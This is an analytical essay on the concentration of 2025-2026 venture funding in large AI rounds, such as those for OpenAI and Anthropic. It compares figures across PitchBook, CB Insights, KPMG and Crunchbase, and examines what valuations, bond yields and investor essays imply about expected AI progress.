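The January PitchBook-NVCA *Venture Monitor* (2026) probably contains a misprint where it says that 0.05% of deals received half of 2025's deal value. NVCA (2026) counts 15,352 deals worth $320 billion, so 0.05% would be eight deals worth $160 billion. But the four largest deals of the first nine months came to $77.5 billion and all US deals in the last three months came to about $70 billion, which together is still less than $160 billion. If the intended figure was 0.5%, or 77 deals, the claim is believable.

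One way to measure this kind of concentration is to square each round's percentage share of the total and add up the squares. The sum is 10,000 if one company gets everything and 10 if a thousand companies get equal amounts. Economists call this the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and normally apply it to companies' shares of sales.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of percentage shares. Global funding in the first quarter of 2026 was roughly $300 billion. OpenAI's $122 billion was 40.7% of that, which adds 1,654 points to the index. Anthropic's $30 billion adds 100 points, xAI's $20 billion adds 44, and the $16 billion raised by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, adds 28. Together the four add about 1,830 points. If no other round was larger than $8 billion, all the others combined add at most 100.

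Five or six equal rounds would produce a score of 1,830 if they took all the money. Most of the quarter's concentration came from OpenAI's round. Without it, the total falls to $178 billion and the other three rounds contribute about 490 points, equivalent to about twenty equal rounds.

The calculated share also depends on the funding total in the denominator. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) reports $286 billion for the quarter, while KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) reports $332.9 billion.

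| Total for the first quarter of 2026 | Points from the four largest rounds | Points from three, without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| $267.2 billion (PitchBook-NVCA, US only) | 2,300 | 740 |
| $286 billion (CB Insights, world) | 2,010 | 580 |
| $300 billion (round figure, world) | 1,830 | 490 |
| $332.9 billion (KPMG, world) | 1,480 | 350 |

The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800 points. That threshold was written for companies selling competing products and doesn't suit funding data, because a start-up can raise 40% of a quarter's venture money without having 40% of any market.

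The index then fell quickly. The four biggest second-quarter rounds in KPMG's report contribute about 860 points: $65 billion for Anthropic, $12 billion for Jeff Bezos's AI company Project Prometheus, $7.4 billion for the Chinese lab DeepSeek and $5 billion for Anduril. The four biggest third-quarter rounds in CB Insights' data contribute fewer than 50 points: $10 billion for OpenAI, $5 billion each for the data-software company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, and $3.9 billion for the data-centre builder Crusoe.

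Megadeals still accounted for about 80% of third-quarter funding, across 299 deals. According to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which uses Crunchbase data, a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more that quarter, up from 14 in the first quarter. Together they took about a third of all funding, less than OpenAI alone had taken six months earlier. Half the quarter's money went to companies founded since 2022.

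The third quarter is therefore hard to classify as concentrated or not. The typical start-up received little of the money, since the median deal in the first nine months was $3.4 million, compared with an average of $49.8 million. But no single company dominated the total as OpenAI had in the first quarter. Future figures may look less concentrated because the databases stop counting a company's share sales as venture funding once it lists. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised on the stock market in November, for example, won't appear in these totals.

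### Why the databases disagree

For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase reported global funding of $159 billion, KPMG $170.9 billion and CB Insights $187.2 billion. The $28.2 billion gap between the highest and lowest totals is larger than any single funding round that quarter.

Some totals differ only because the reports cover different regions. KPMG and the PitchBook-NVCA report both use PitchBook's data, but KPMG covers the world and PitchBook-NVCA covers only companies headquartered in the United States. KPMG's total for the second quarter is therefore $227 billion, while PitchBook-NVCA's is about $145 billion. The databases themselves differ most in their coverage of deals outside the United States. For 2025, CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) reports $328 billion in the United States and $141 billion elsewhere, while PitchBook's figures are $319 billion and about $189 billion.

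Deciding what counts as an AI company is harder. PitchBook gives companies several labels, and its AI label covers Stripe, which processes payments, and Polymarket, a betting market. Of the 15 large private companies that PitchBook-NVCA lists with their labels, 13 are marked as AI. Stripe uses AI, but so do most software companies, so under a definition this wide AI's share of funding will tend towards 100% as the technology spreads. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at only "more than a quarter" of global funding in 2025, while SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports more than half for the same year. Errors in recording deals could not plausibly explain a gap that wide, so Bain must be using a much narrower definition.

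A database's definition of an AI company can also change. In October 2025 CB Insights reported that AI companies accounted for 22% of deals in the first nine months of the year. The growth rates in its data a year later imply about 36% for the same period. AI's share of the money hardly changed between the two versions, which suggests that CB Insights relabelled many small companies as AI. Comparing the original 22% with the 35% it reports for 2026 would give the false impression of a boom in AI deals, when their number fell by 21.4%.

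The databases also define venture capital differently. CB Insights' list of Europe's largest fundraisers in the third quarter includes Liverpool FC, a football club, with $2.2 billion. PitchBook counts direct corporate investments and deals that mix shares and debt, but excludes pure loans. For the third quarter, CB Insights reports that AI companies raised $103 billion, and Crunchbase reports $102 billion. But AI's share of total funding is 55% in CB Insights' data and 64% in Crunchbase's, because CB Insights counts $28 billion more funding overall.

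Even the databases' agreement on AI may be partly coincidence, because CB Insights credits OpenAI with $10 billion in that quarter, while Crunchbase's data shows no company raising more than $5 billion. Crunchbase may have assigned the $10 billion to another quarter or treated it as part of an earlier round.

Finally, totals change after publication. KPMG (2025) first counted 7,579 deals for the third quarter of 2025. Three months later, the count for that quarter was 9,434, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*, a summary of KPMG's next report. Small deals are often reported late, so the deal count for the newest quarter is nearly always too low.

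Dollar totals are steadier, but later revisions can raise or lower them. KPMG first put funding for the last quarter of 2025 at $138.1 billion, then lowered the figure to $128.6 billion in *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) and raised it to $131.2 billion in July. AI's share of funding also changes. In October 2025 Crunchbase put it at 46% for the third quarter, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025). The comparison that International Business Times made a year later implies 50% for the same quarter.

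None of this changes the broad result for the United States, where AI's share rose by about 20 percentage points between 2025 and the first half of 2026 in one database using the same definition throughout. Changes of four or five points are less reliable, especially if they come from comparing different companies' press releases.

### Money promised, paid and counted twice

The announced size of a funding round can include money that investors had already promised. Anthropic's May round, for example, included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier and $50 billion of new money. A database that had recorded the $15 billion when it was first promised would count it twice.

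Taking it out would lower AI's share of US deal value in the second quarter only slightly, from about 82% to 79%. Anthropic's share would fall more, from 45% to 38%.

PitchBook-NVCA notes that many of the largest rounds are paid in tranches or include money promised earlier. If a lab announces a $30 billion round and receives $10 billion a year for three years, a database could record $30 billion at the announcement or $10 billion each year. Recording the full amount at the announcement makes funding in that quarter look more concentrated than the cash payments were, and it counts money that may never arrive if the lab misses its conditions. A database that recorded both the announcement and the payments would count the $30 billion twice.

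Double counting also affects estimates of who supplied the money. KPMG reports that deals with a corporate investor came to $274.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 80% of the global total. According to a footnote, this is the full value of every round in which a corporation took part, including other investors' money. If a chip company puts $100 million into a $10 billion round, the whole $10 billion goes into the corporate total.

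The same money also goes into the totals for other kinds of investor. PitchBook-NVCA's figures for the first half of 2026 show $330.1 billion in US rounds with corporate investors and $325.1 billion in rounds with crossover investors (mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign funds that buy into private companies). These add up to $655 billion, though all US rounds came to $412.7 billion.

The databases don't show how much of the money in the largest rounds came from technology companies. Stanford writes that "much of the capital" in the four largest deals of 2025 came from them, but gives no amounts. A rough calculation supports the idea that most of the money in 2026 came from outside venture funds. US venture funds held $278.5 billion in uninvested capital at the end of September 2025 and raised another $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. If they had invested all of it in American start-ups,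 they would still have been about $60 billion short of what those companies raised in that half-year. Corporations, sovereign funds, mutual funds and foreign investors must have supplied that $60 billion, and in practice far more, since no fund invests all its money in six months.

### Did the giant rounds take money from other start-ups?

According to Stanford, the four largest deals of 2025 probably did not draw money away from startups in other fields. Technology companies were spending heavily on AI from their own profits, and if Microsoft or Amazon had not invested the money in an AI lab, it would be unlikely to have gone to a small biotech company.

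However, the number of deals has fallen while funding has doubled, which suggests that the largest companies may be taking money that would otherwise have gone to others. CB Insights counted almost 23,500 deals worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, 18.1% fewer than a year earlier. In the third quarter the drop was 23.2%.

But deal counts are the least reliable figures in these databases. KPMG first counted 8,341 deals for the third quarter of 2026, which is 10% more than its first count for the same quarter of 2025 but 12% fewer than its later, fuller count for that quarter. The fall CB Insights reports may have the same cause, at least partly, if it compares a new count with one that includes a year of late additions.

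PitchBook tries to correct for deals it records late by estimating how many it will eventually find. It had recorded about 7,500 US deals for the first half of 2026 and estimated that the final count would be 9,646, which would be 18% above half of the 2025 total. It also expected a record number of companies to raise their first venture round in 2026. The correction may be too large, since PitchBook lowered its estimate for 2025 from 17,021 in April to 16,348 in July.

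In CB Insights' own figures, AI deals fell by 21.4%, which implies that all other deals fell by about 16%. This also fits poorly with the idea that AI is taking funding from other fields. If the giant rounds crowded anyone out, small AI companies seem to have suffered at least as much as companies in other fields.

Dollar amounts are better evidence than deal counts because missing small deals hardly affects them. US rounds under $100 million raised $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, almost the same pace as in 2025, when they raised about $106 billion over the full year. Their share of the total fell from 33.1% to 12.5% because the total grew. Companies outside AI raised $57 billion in the half-year, slightly more than half of their 2025 total. That pace is less than half that of 2021, but nearly all of the decline came before 2024, when AI rounds were much smaller.

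This supports Stanford's view for small and early rounds, but it can't show what would have happened without OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies outside AI might have raised more in 2026, since stock markets were near record highs and investors were spending freely.

The case for diversion is stronger among larger, older start-ups. The rounds that crossover investors joined in the first half of 2026 were worth more than twice as much as those they joined in all of 2025, yet they took part in fewer deals than at any time since 2019. PitchBook-NVCA says their caution has hurt the growth-stage companies that used to rely on them for money before going public. A mutual fund can hold only a limited amount in private companies, and any money it puts into Anthropic counts towards that limit.

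Corporate investors also became choosier, joining only 21.1% of US deals, the lowest share in a decade. PitchBook-NVCA suggests that many companies are holding on to cash to pay their own AI bills. Corporate spending on computing may therefore have diverted some money from start-ups, separately from any lab's funding round.

Lending is also concentrated in fewer, larger deals. Start-ups borrowed $64.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, but in only 280 recorded loans, compared with 1,119 in 2025. One SpaceX refinancing accounted for $20 billion.

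### The firms that raise the funds

Limited partners' money has also gone to fewer firms. In the first quarter of 2026, five firms raised 73.1% of new commitments to US venture funds. The next ten raised 15.4%, and all others raised 11.5%. PitchBook-NVCA names six firms that together raised 76.2%: Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Battery Ventures, Kleiner Perkins and Lux Capital.

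A single quarter is too short to judge concentration. PitchBook assigns all of a fund's money to the date of its final close, so a firm that spends a year raising $10 billion appears to raise it in a day. Big firms also raise several funds at once and then none for a year or two. If three of them close funds in January, a few firms will appear to dominate fundraising in the first quarter.

The half-year figures are somewhat less extreme. Andreessen Horowitz raised $14.2 billion, Founders Fund $10.6 billion and Thrive $10 billion, together 48.1% of the $72.4 billion total. On the index used above for funding rounds, the three firms contribute about 790 points, fewer than OpenAI's round alone but far more than the largest rounds of the third quarter. KPMG reports that commitments in the third quarter still favoured large funds and experienced managers, but it doesn't give a share.

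Fundraising outside the top venture firms has shrunk for years. US firms closed 1,817 funds in 2022, 907 in 2025 and 405 in the first half of 2026. Funds closed in that half-year averaged $188 million, but the median was $10.8 million. Experienced firms raised 89% of the money, the highest share in a decade.

According to PitchBook-NVCA, old funds are returning too little cash, so LPs are saving their new commitments for the managers they trust most. A $10 million fund that can't close as a result, for example, can't make the twenty seed investments it planned. The cash shortage began well before the giant AI rounds of 2026, so it, rather than those rounds, may explain any real fall in the number of small deals.

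Dry powder is a better guide to who can invest over the next few years, because it builds up over many fundraising rounds. According to Stanford's note, funds of $500 million or more hold over half of it, though they were only 6.1% of the funds closed since 2018. The note's main text puts their share of dry powder at 54.8%, while its summary puts it at 58.7%, up from 39.9% a decade earlier. The note doesn't explain the difference, but the summary may use later data or a figure from an earlier draft. The 54.8% figure is safer to quote because it probably dates from March 2025, like the data in the chart beside it.

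This concentration gives a few firms considerable power over young companies. The three firms that raised the most collected $34.8 billion in six months, enough to pay for about 1,800 Series A rounds at the median size of $19.4 million. A founder whom all three turn down can still ask other investors, but few have as much money. The firms have less power over frontier labs, since the same sum would have bought only 3.6% of Anthropic in May.

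## What valuations, surveys and past booms reveal about expected AI progress

A venture firm that buys shares in an AI company presumably expects to make money, but it doesn't have to expect rapid progress in AI. It may think today's models will sell well for years, or that someone else will soon pay more for the shares. So counting deals isn't enough to work out what investors believe about AI.

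### Four reasons for moving into AI

The crypto firms that widened their funds to include AI may have expected fast progress in the field. They may also have been reacting to falling crypto prices, to limited partners who wanted AI investments, or to founders who had switched fields. These explanations imply different timing and different investments.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
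|---|---|---|
| Belief in fast progress | The firm buys companies that succeed only if models improve a lot, and keeps doing so after crypto recovers | It mostly buys businesses that today's models can already support |
| Falling crypto prices | AI investing starts after crypto falls and shrinks when crypto recovers | AI investing starts while crypto is doing well |
| LPs' demand | Firms widen their mandates just before raising money, and wide funds raise it more easily | Firms widen their mandates after LPs have committed |
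| Founders changing field | The new investments are mostly in people the firm knew through crypto | The founders are strangers to the firm |

Some dates count against the simplest explanations for crypto investors' move into AI. Paradigm led Nous Research's round in April 2025, six months before Bitcoin began its long fall, so the fall can't explain that deal. Andreessen Horowitz opened its crypto fund to AI after limited partners had committed the money, so it didn't need the AI label to raise that fund, though it may have been thinking of the next one.

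The firms' investments are a more ambiguous sign of how much AI progress they expect. Chris Dixon of a16z thinks existing AI is good enough to support a new generation of products, which would be a reason to invest even if models stopped improving. Framework's robotics investments depend much more on progress, since its partners compare today's robots to a language model from 2019. Framework also says it is following founders it knows, which anyone could check against a list of its investments and the founders' previous jobs.

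LPs also have their own reasons to want AI investments. According to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, venture firms have been promising LPs cash returns from access to the leading labs, after years of poor distributions. Before Anthropic listed in November, an LP that had waited a decade for its money may have wanted a share of the company mainly because a listing was near. Such an LP would have been betting on the stock market over the next year or two, which requires no opinion about AI in 2035.

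The best test would be a recovery in crypto without much news about AI. If Bitcoin doubled and these firms kept investing the same share of their money in AI, falling crypto prices would look like a poor explanation.

### What a $965 billion price implies

Prices seem more promising than portfolios, because a price is a number that somebody agreed to pay. Suppose an investor bought into Anthropic's May 2026 round at $965 billion and wants 25% a year for five years. The company then needs an expected value in 2031 of

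$965 billion × 1.25⁵ ≈ $2.9 trillion.

If Anthropic issues new shares that shrink the investor's stake by a tenth, it needs about $3.3 trillion. Ignoring dilution, and supposing that the shares are worthless if the company fails, all of these beliefs justify the same price:

| Chance of success | Value needed in 2031 if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | $3.3 trillion |
| 50% | $5.9 trillion |
| 10% | $29 trillion |

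An investor in the first row may expect a very large software company, while one in the last row probably expects AI to take over a good part of the world's work. Both can buy into the same round at the same price per share, so the price doesn't show which of them is the typical buyer. It also doesn't show when buyers expect AI to advance. A company could be worth $2.9 trillion in 2031 because of its profits that year or because buyers in 2031 expect a breakthrough in 2040.

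The 25% annual return is also an assumption. A late investor in May might have accepted less, since Anthropic already had large revenues and would probably list soon. At 12% a year, the required value falls to $1.7 trillion.

PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, uses that 12% to calculate how much free cash flow (cash left after costs and investments) would justify the May price. With long-run growth of 3% a year, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of it in 2030. Rolfes expects a mature AI company to keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, so revenue would have to reach $345 billion to $450 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in late May, so it would have to grow by 62% to 73% a year. That is slower than it had been growing but faster than any software company has managed at that size.

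An investor who insists on a 25% annual return needs far more. Buyers in 2031 who want a 12% annual return and expect 3% annual growth will pay about eleven times the next year's free cash flow. To pay $2.9 trillion, they would have to expect about $265 billion in free cash flow that year, which would require revenue of roughly $760 billion to $880 billion at Rolfes's margins.

These are huge sales for one company, but they don't require the economy to change radically. Even $450 billion is only about 1.4% of current US GDP, and Anthropic could conceivably earn that by selling better versions of its current coding and office tools.

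Spectacular progress would not guarantee the profits either. If several labs can sell equally good models, competition will pass most of the benefit to customers. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic spent 71 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. If its gross margin stays below 35%, Rolfes values the company at only $180 billion to $290 billion. An investor could therefore be certain that AI will soon outperform every human programmer and still decline to buy Anthropic shares at a $965 billion valuation.

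Rolfes's other scenarios value the company at $550 billion to $875 billion in the base case and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in the bull case. If each scenario is valued at the middle of its range, the May price is consistent with a 37% chance of the bull case and a 63% chance of the base case, but also with a 51% chance of the bull case, 29% of the base case and 20% of the bear case. Rolfes gives no probabilities, and they can't be worked out from the price alone.

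By the end of its first day of trading in November, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, more than the top of Rolfes's bull range. Investors' forecasts and the return they required had probably both changed since May, but the two prices alone don't show by how much. If investors still expected Anthropic to be worth $2.9 trillion in May 2031, someone buying at the November price would earn about 12% a year. The whole rise could have come from public investors accepting that return, which is lower than the May investor wanted, with no change in anybody's forecast.

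### When a headline valuation is too high

A private company's headline valuation also doesn't account for the better rights that its newest investors often get. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, estimated this error for 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read each company's certificate of incorporation to find what each class of shares would receive if the company did well or badly. They then treated the shares as options, whose value depends on such outcomes, and solved for the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth what investors had paid. From that total, they calculated the value of each of the other classes.

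Gornall and Strebulaev's clearest case is the payments company Square. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million Square shares, of every kind, gave the reported valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised the new investors, and not its employees, at least $18.56 per share if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. When Square listed a year later at $9 a share, the new investors received extra shares to make up the difference.

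A company's reported valuation can rise while the company loses value. In August 2008, after several failed launches and during a financial crisis, SpaceX raised money by promising the new investors twice their money back. Its headline valuation rose 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell 67%.

In the journal version of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) find that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and more than twice fair value for 14 companies. Guarantees like Square's were fairly rare. According to their December 2019 draft, about 15% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a return at listing, while 30% had put those investors ahead of all other shareholders. After correcting for such terms, they found that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

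The average of 1.48 is a poor guide for Anthropic, though dividing the company's May valuation by it would give $652 billion. A right to be repaid first is most useful when a buyer might acquire the company cheaply, and hardly anybody could have afforded Anthropic. A listing was much more likely, and preferred shares normally turn into common shares when a company lists. Only a guarantee like Square's would have made a large difference. In any case, the stock market soon valued the company well above the May price.

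Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and Strebulaev surveyed 885 venture capitalists some years before the present boom, and Gornall and Strebulaev report that 91% thought unicorns were overvalued. Many were presumably still buying shares in them. A partner can think that unicorns in general cost too much but make an exception for a favourite company, or buy because the contract provides protection. The respondents also said that a company's management team mattered somewhat more than its product or technology when they chose investments. An investor who backs Anthropic because of its founders may therefore have no precise forecast of what its models will do.

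### Interest rates and transformative AI

Bond prices avoid some of these difficulties, since the price of a government bond doesn't depend on a company's founders, margins or competitors. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high if markets expect transformative AI soon. The paper considers two extreme outcomes, one in which AI does what people want and raises world GDP growth above 30% a year, and one in which AI doesn't do what people want and causes human extinction.

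Both give people less reason to save. Somebody who expects to be ten times richer in a decade would rather spend now, and so would somebody who expects to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest model the relationship is

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. The last term, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in certain growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate.

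Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, which in this model rise with the prospect of either fast growth or extinction. Fast growth might raise companies' profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make future profits worth less today. Extinction makes shares worthless. A high stock market could therefore coexist with many beliefs about AI.

Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and interest rates are connected using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar connection between expected growth and real rates using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. The weakness is that these data come from ordinary times. The bond data start in 1985 at the earliest, and no large economy has grown at close to 30% a year since then.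 The periods also overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than points on the chart.

In their original post of January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. Halperin said in a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Halperin still thought this was far too low for a market that believed "what the people in San Francisco believe", and attributed much of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy.

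If investors are unsure whether transformative AI is coming, the rise in interest rates should depend on how likely they think it is. Suppose a dollar paid in 30 years is worth nothing to today's buyer if transformative AI comes first, because people will then be either dead or so rich that another dollar hardly matters. A 20% chance of that makes a 30-year bond worth 20% less, and spreading the loss over 30 years gives the increase in its yearly yield.

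| Chance of transformative AI within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 8 points |

If the 30-year rate would have been 2% without AI, a one-in-five chance would raise it to 2.75%. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI, so this is not evidence that investors believe in such a chance. A rate of 2.75% is hard to reconcile with near-certainty, but it is quite compatible with odds that most people would find alarming. Shorter bonds are a stricter test of short timelines, since a 20% chance within ten years would add about 2.3 percentage points to a ten-year rate.

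This may also explain why venture investors and bond investors appear to disagree much more than they do. A venture fund can earn its returns from an outcome with a one-in-ten chance, but that chance barely affects a bond's price.

### Could fast growth leave interest rates low?

The economists Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that a 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still predicts higher real rates from either fast growth or extinction risk. But the prediction has faced several challenges. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly brings new kinds of goods, for example, people may still value extra money as they get richer. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a good reason to save for it.

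Caleb Maresca of New York University makes a more damaging objection, that transformative AI could itself cause low interest rates. In a model whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own shares and other risky assets. People who depend on wages may become poorer, or fear that they will, so they buy safe bonds to protect themselves. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of bonds rises from 6% to over 20%.

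*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes a middle position. It calculates that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 for five big technology companies to break even on their spending on data centres and other equipment. Allowing for further jumps of the same size, it estimates that AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. It puts long-run growth at about 7% a year on average, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the future is so uncertain that people also want safe savings.

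Their method assumes that the technology companies' spending decisions are sound. If Amazon and Microsoft are overbuilding, the excess still appears in the model as a forecast of rapid growth. So the method is useful for working out what the spending implies, but not for judging whether it is wise.

Chow and colleagues' argument is strongest against the extreme claim that markets confidently expect explosive growth within a few years and that everyone will share in it. It is much weaker against 7% growth, or growth that mostly benefits shareholders. Even a rise in rates would be ambiguous, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push up rates whether or not the data centres make money. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bonds might be starting to reflect AI spending.

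### Bond yields when labs release models

Another approach is to look at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

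Bond yields move for many reasons, so the researchers tested how often such a pattern would appear by chance. They repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates per year the same. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which isn't convincing.

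They also split the releases using Metaculus, a volunteer forecasting website. For 17 releases, the typical forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and for 13 it moved later. The fall in yields came almost entirely from the first group, where the chance figures were 0.7% for the short window and 4% for the long one. The second group showed no clear change. This makes coincidence less likely, because random bond movements would be unlikely to match changes in volunteers' AI forecasts.

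Under Chow and colleagues' theory, news that transformative AI is closer should raise interest rates, but Andrews and Farboodi found that rates fell after a typical release. In the simple model, the fall means that investors expect slower consumption growth or think that an extreme outcome such as extinction has become less likely. The first reading implies that each release cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over 30 releases, which is nearly three quarters of a 2% growth rate. It is hard to believe that bond investors had become so pessimistic while share investors were pouring money into AI.

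*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) noted a similar problem in an earlier version of the study, where the 2023 and 2024 releases together seemed to lower long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points from an average of around 4.25%. Björkegren also found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

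Yields could also fall on good news for other reasons. One is Maresca's unequal growth. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes rich households richer and that they save much of the gain, which pushes rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would help the US government pay its debts, making its bonds safer. If so, insurance against an American default should get cheaper around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

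They found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares either. This is odd if the releases were important news about AI, though share buyers may have already expected them, or good news for Nvidia may have been bad news for other companies. The study gives decent evidence that bond investors care about AI releases. Whether the result means that they see the releases as good or bad news depends on the model used to interpret it, and the same bond data can't be used to choose that model.

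### What investors say and what they fund

Investors also publish their opinions, which are easier to interpret than bond yields but come from people with a financial interest in AI. David George, a partner at a16z, argues in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026) that AI is making thinking much cheaper and won't cause permanent mass unemployment. The share of Americans working in farming fell from about a third in the early 20th century to about 2% by 2017, and the rest found other jobs. George expects the same to happen again because people will want more thinking when it costs less.

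The argument works well against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, but less well against the fear that AI will be able to do the new jobs too. Tractors replaced farm workers but couldn't also do office jobs such as typing. To be confident that displaced workers will find something else, George must expect AI to leave many useful tasks to people, either because it can't do them or because customers prefer a human. The essay is enthusiastic about AI, but its confidence about jobs therefore depends on AI having limits.

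George's own example of electricity is a difficult one for venture investors because adoption was slow. Around 1900, only 5% of American factories used electricity to power their machines, and it didn't reach almost 80% of manufacturing power until 1930. A ten-year fund that invested in electrification in 1900 would have had to sell long before most of the benefits arrived. An investor who takes the comparison seriously would need to either expect AI to spread much faster or plan to sell the shares to someone who can hold them longer.

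The essay carries a notice that it gives the author's views, not the firm's, and a16z's portfolio doesn't commit it to one view. The firm has invested in AI labs and robots, and in many companies that buy AI from others. According to Axios, it also signed a public letter in favour of open-weight models, which could take business from the leading labs. Cheap models hurt labs' margins but lower costs for start-ups that use them, so a firm that invests in both can do well whether models are cheap or expensive.

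Sequoia's partners have published both doubt and excitement about AI. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn took Nvidia's expected yearly chip sales, doubled them to cover the other costs of data centres, and doubled them again to leave a profit for the companies using the chips. He concluded that AI had to earn about $600 billion a year, far more than it was earning. In January 2026 two other partners, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, announced in *2026: This is AGI* that artificial general intelligence had in effect arrived, as software agents that can work through a problem on their own. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Sequoia's definition is looser, so an investor can believe in AGI in that sense without expecting anything close to 30% growth.

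Four months later, Sequoia helped lead Anthropic's $965 billion round. Cahn's doubts don't necessarily conflict with that investment, because the average AI company can lose money while the best one makes a fortune. Partners at the same firm can also disagree.

### Were the optimists right?

Optimistic forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

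Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was too cautious as well, expecting models to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

Todd didn't score venture investors as a group. An investor who believed the labs' chief executives in early 2025 would have had a more accurate picture of AI than one who believed the superforecasters, and the labs' biggest investors probably did believe the executives. But most of these investors also stood to gain from sounding confident, and few published forecasts precise enough to score.

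A small delay in progress needn't ruin an investment. If Anthropic takes six years to reach $2.9 trillion instead of five, an investor who paid the May price earns about 20% a year instead of 25%. Choosing the wrong company is much worse. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in 2026, and Axios later reported that its shares were 15% below their listing price and 49% below their peak. SpaceX's share price also depends on its rocket and satellite businesses, but Axios attributed the fall to Wall Street's growing doubts about its AI business, at a time when AI itself was improving faster than almost anyone had forecast.

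### The case for a bubble and the case against

A price is a bubble if buyers can't justify it by the cash they expect the asset to produce, and pay it because they hope to sell to somebody else for more. The case for calling AI a bubble starts with the money going into equipment. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
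|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The comparison is rough, because these companies also build outside the United States and spend some of the money on other things, such as warehouses. But the increase since 2023 is mostly for AI. If the equipment lasts five years, what the companies buy in 2026 and 2027 will lose about $370 billion in value a year, nearly four times the combined annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached in July. The companies will use some of the equipment for search, advertising and other businesses, but they still need a lot of new income.

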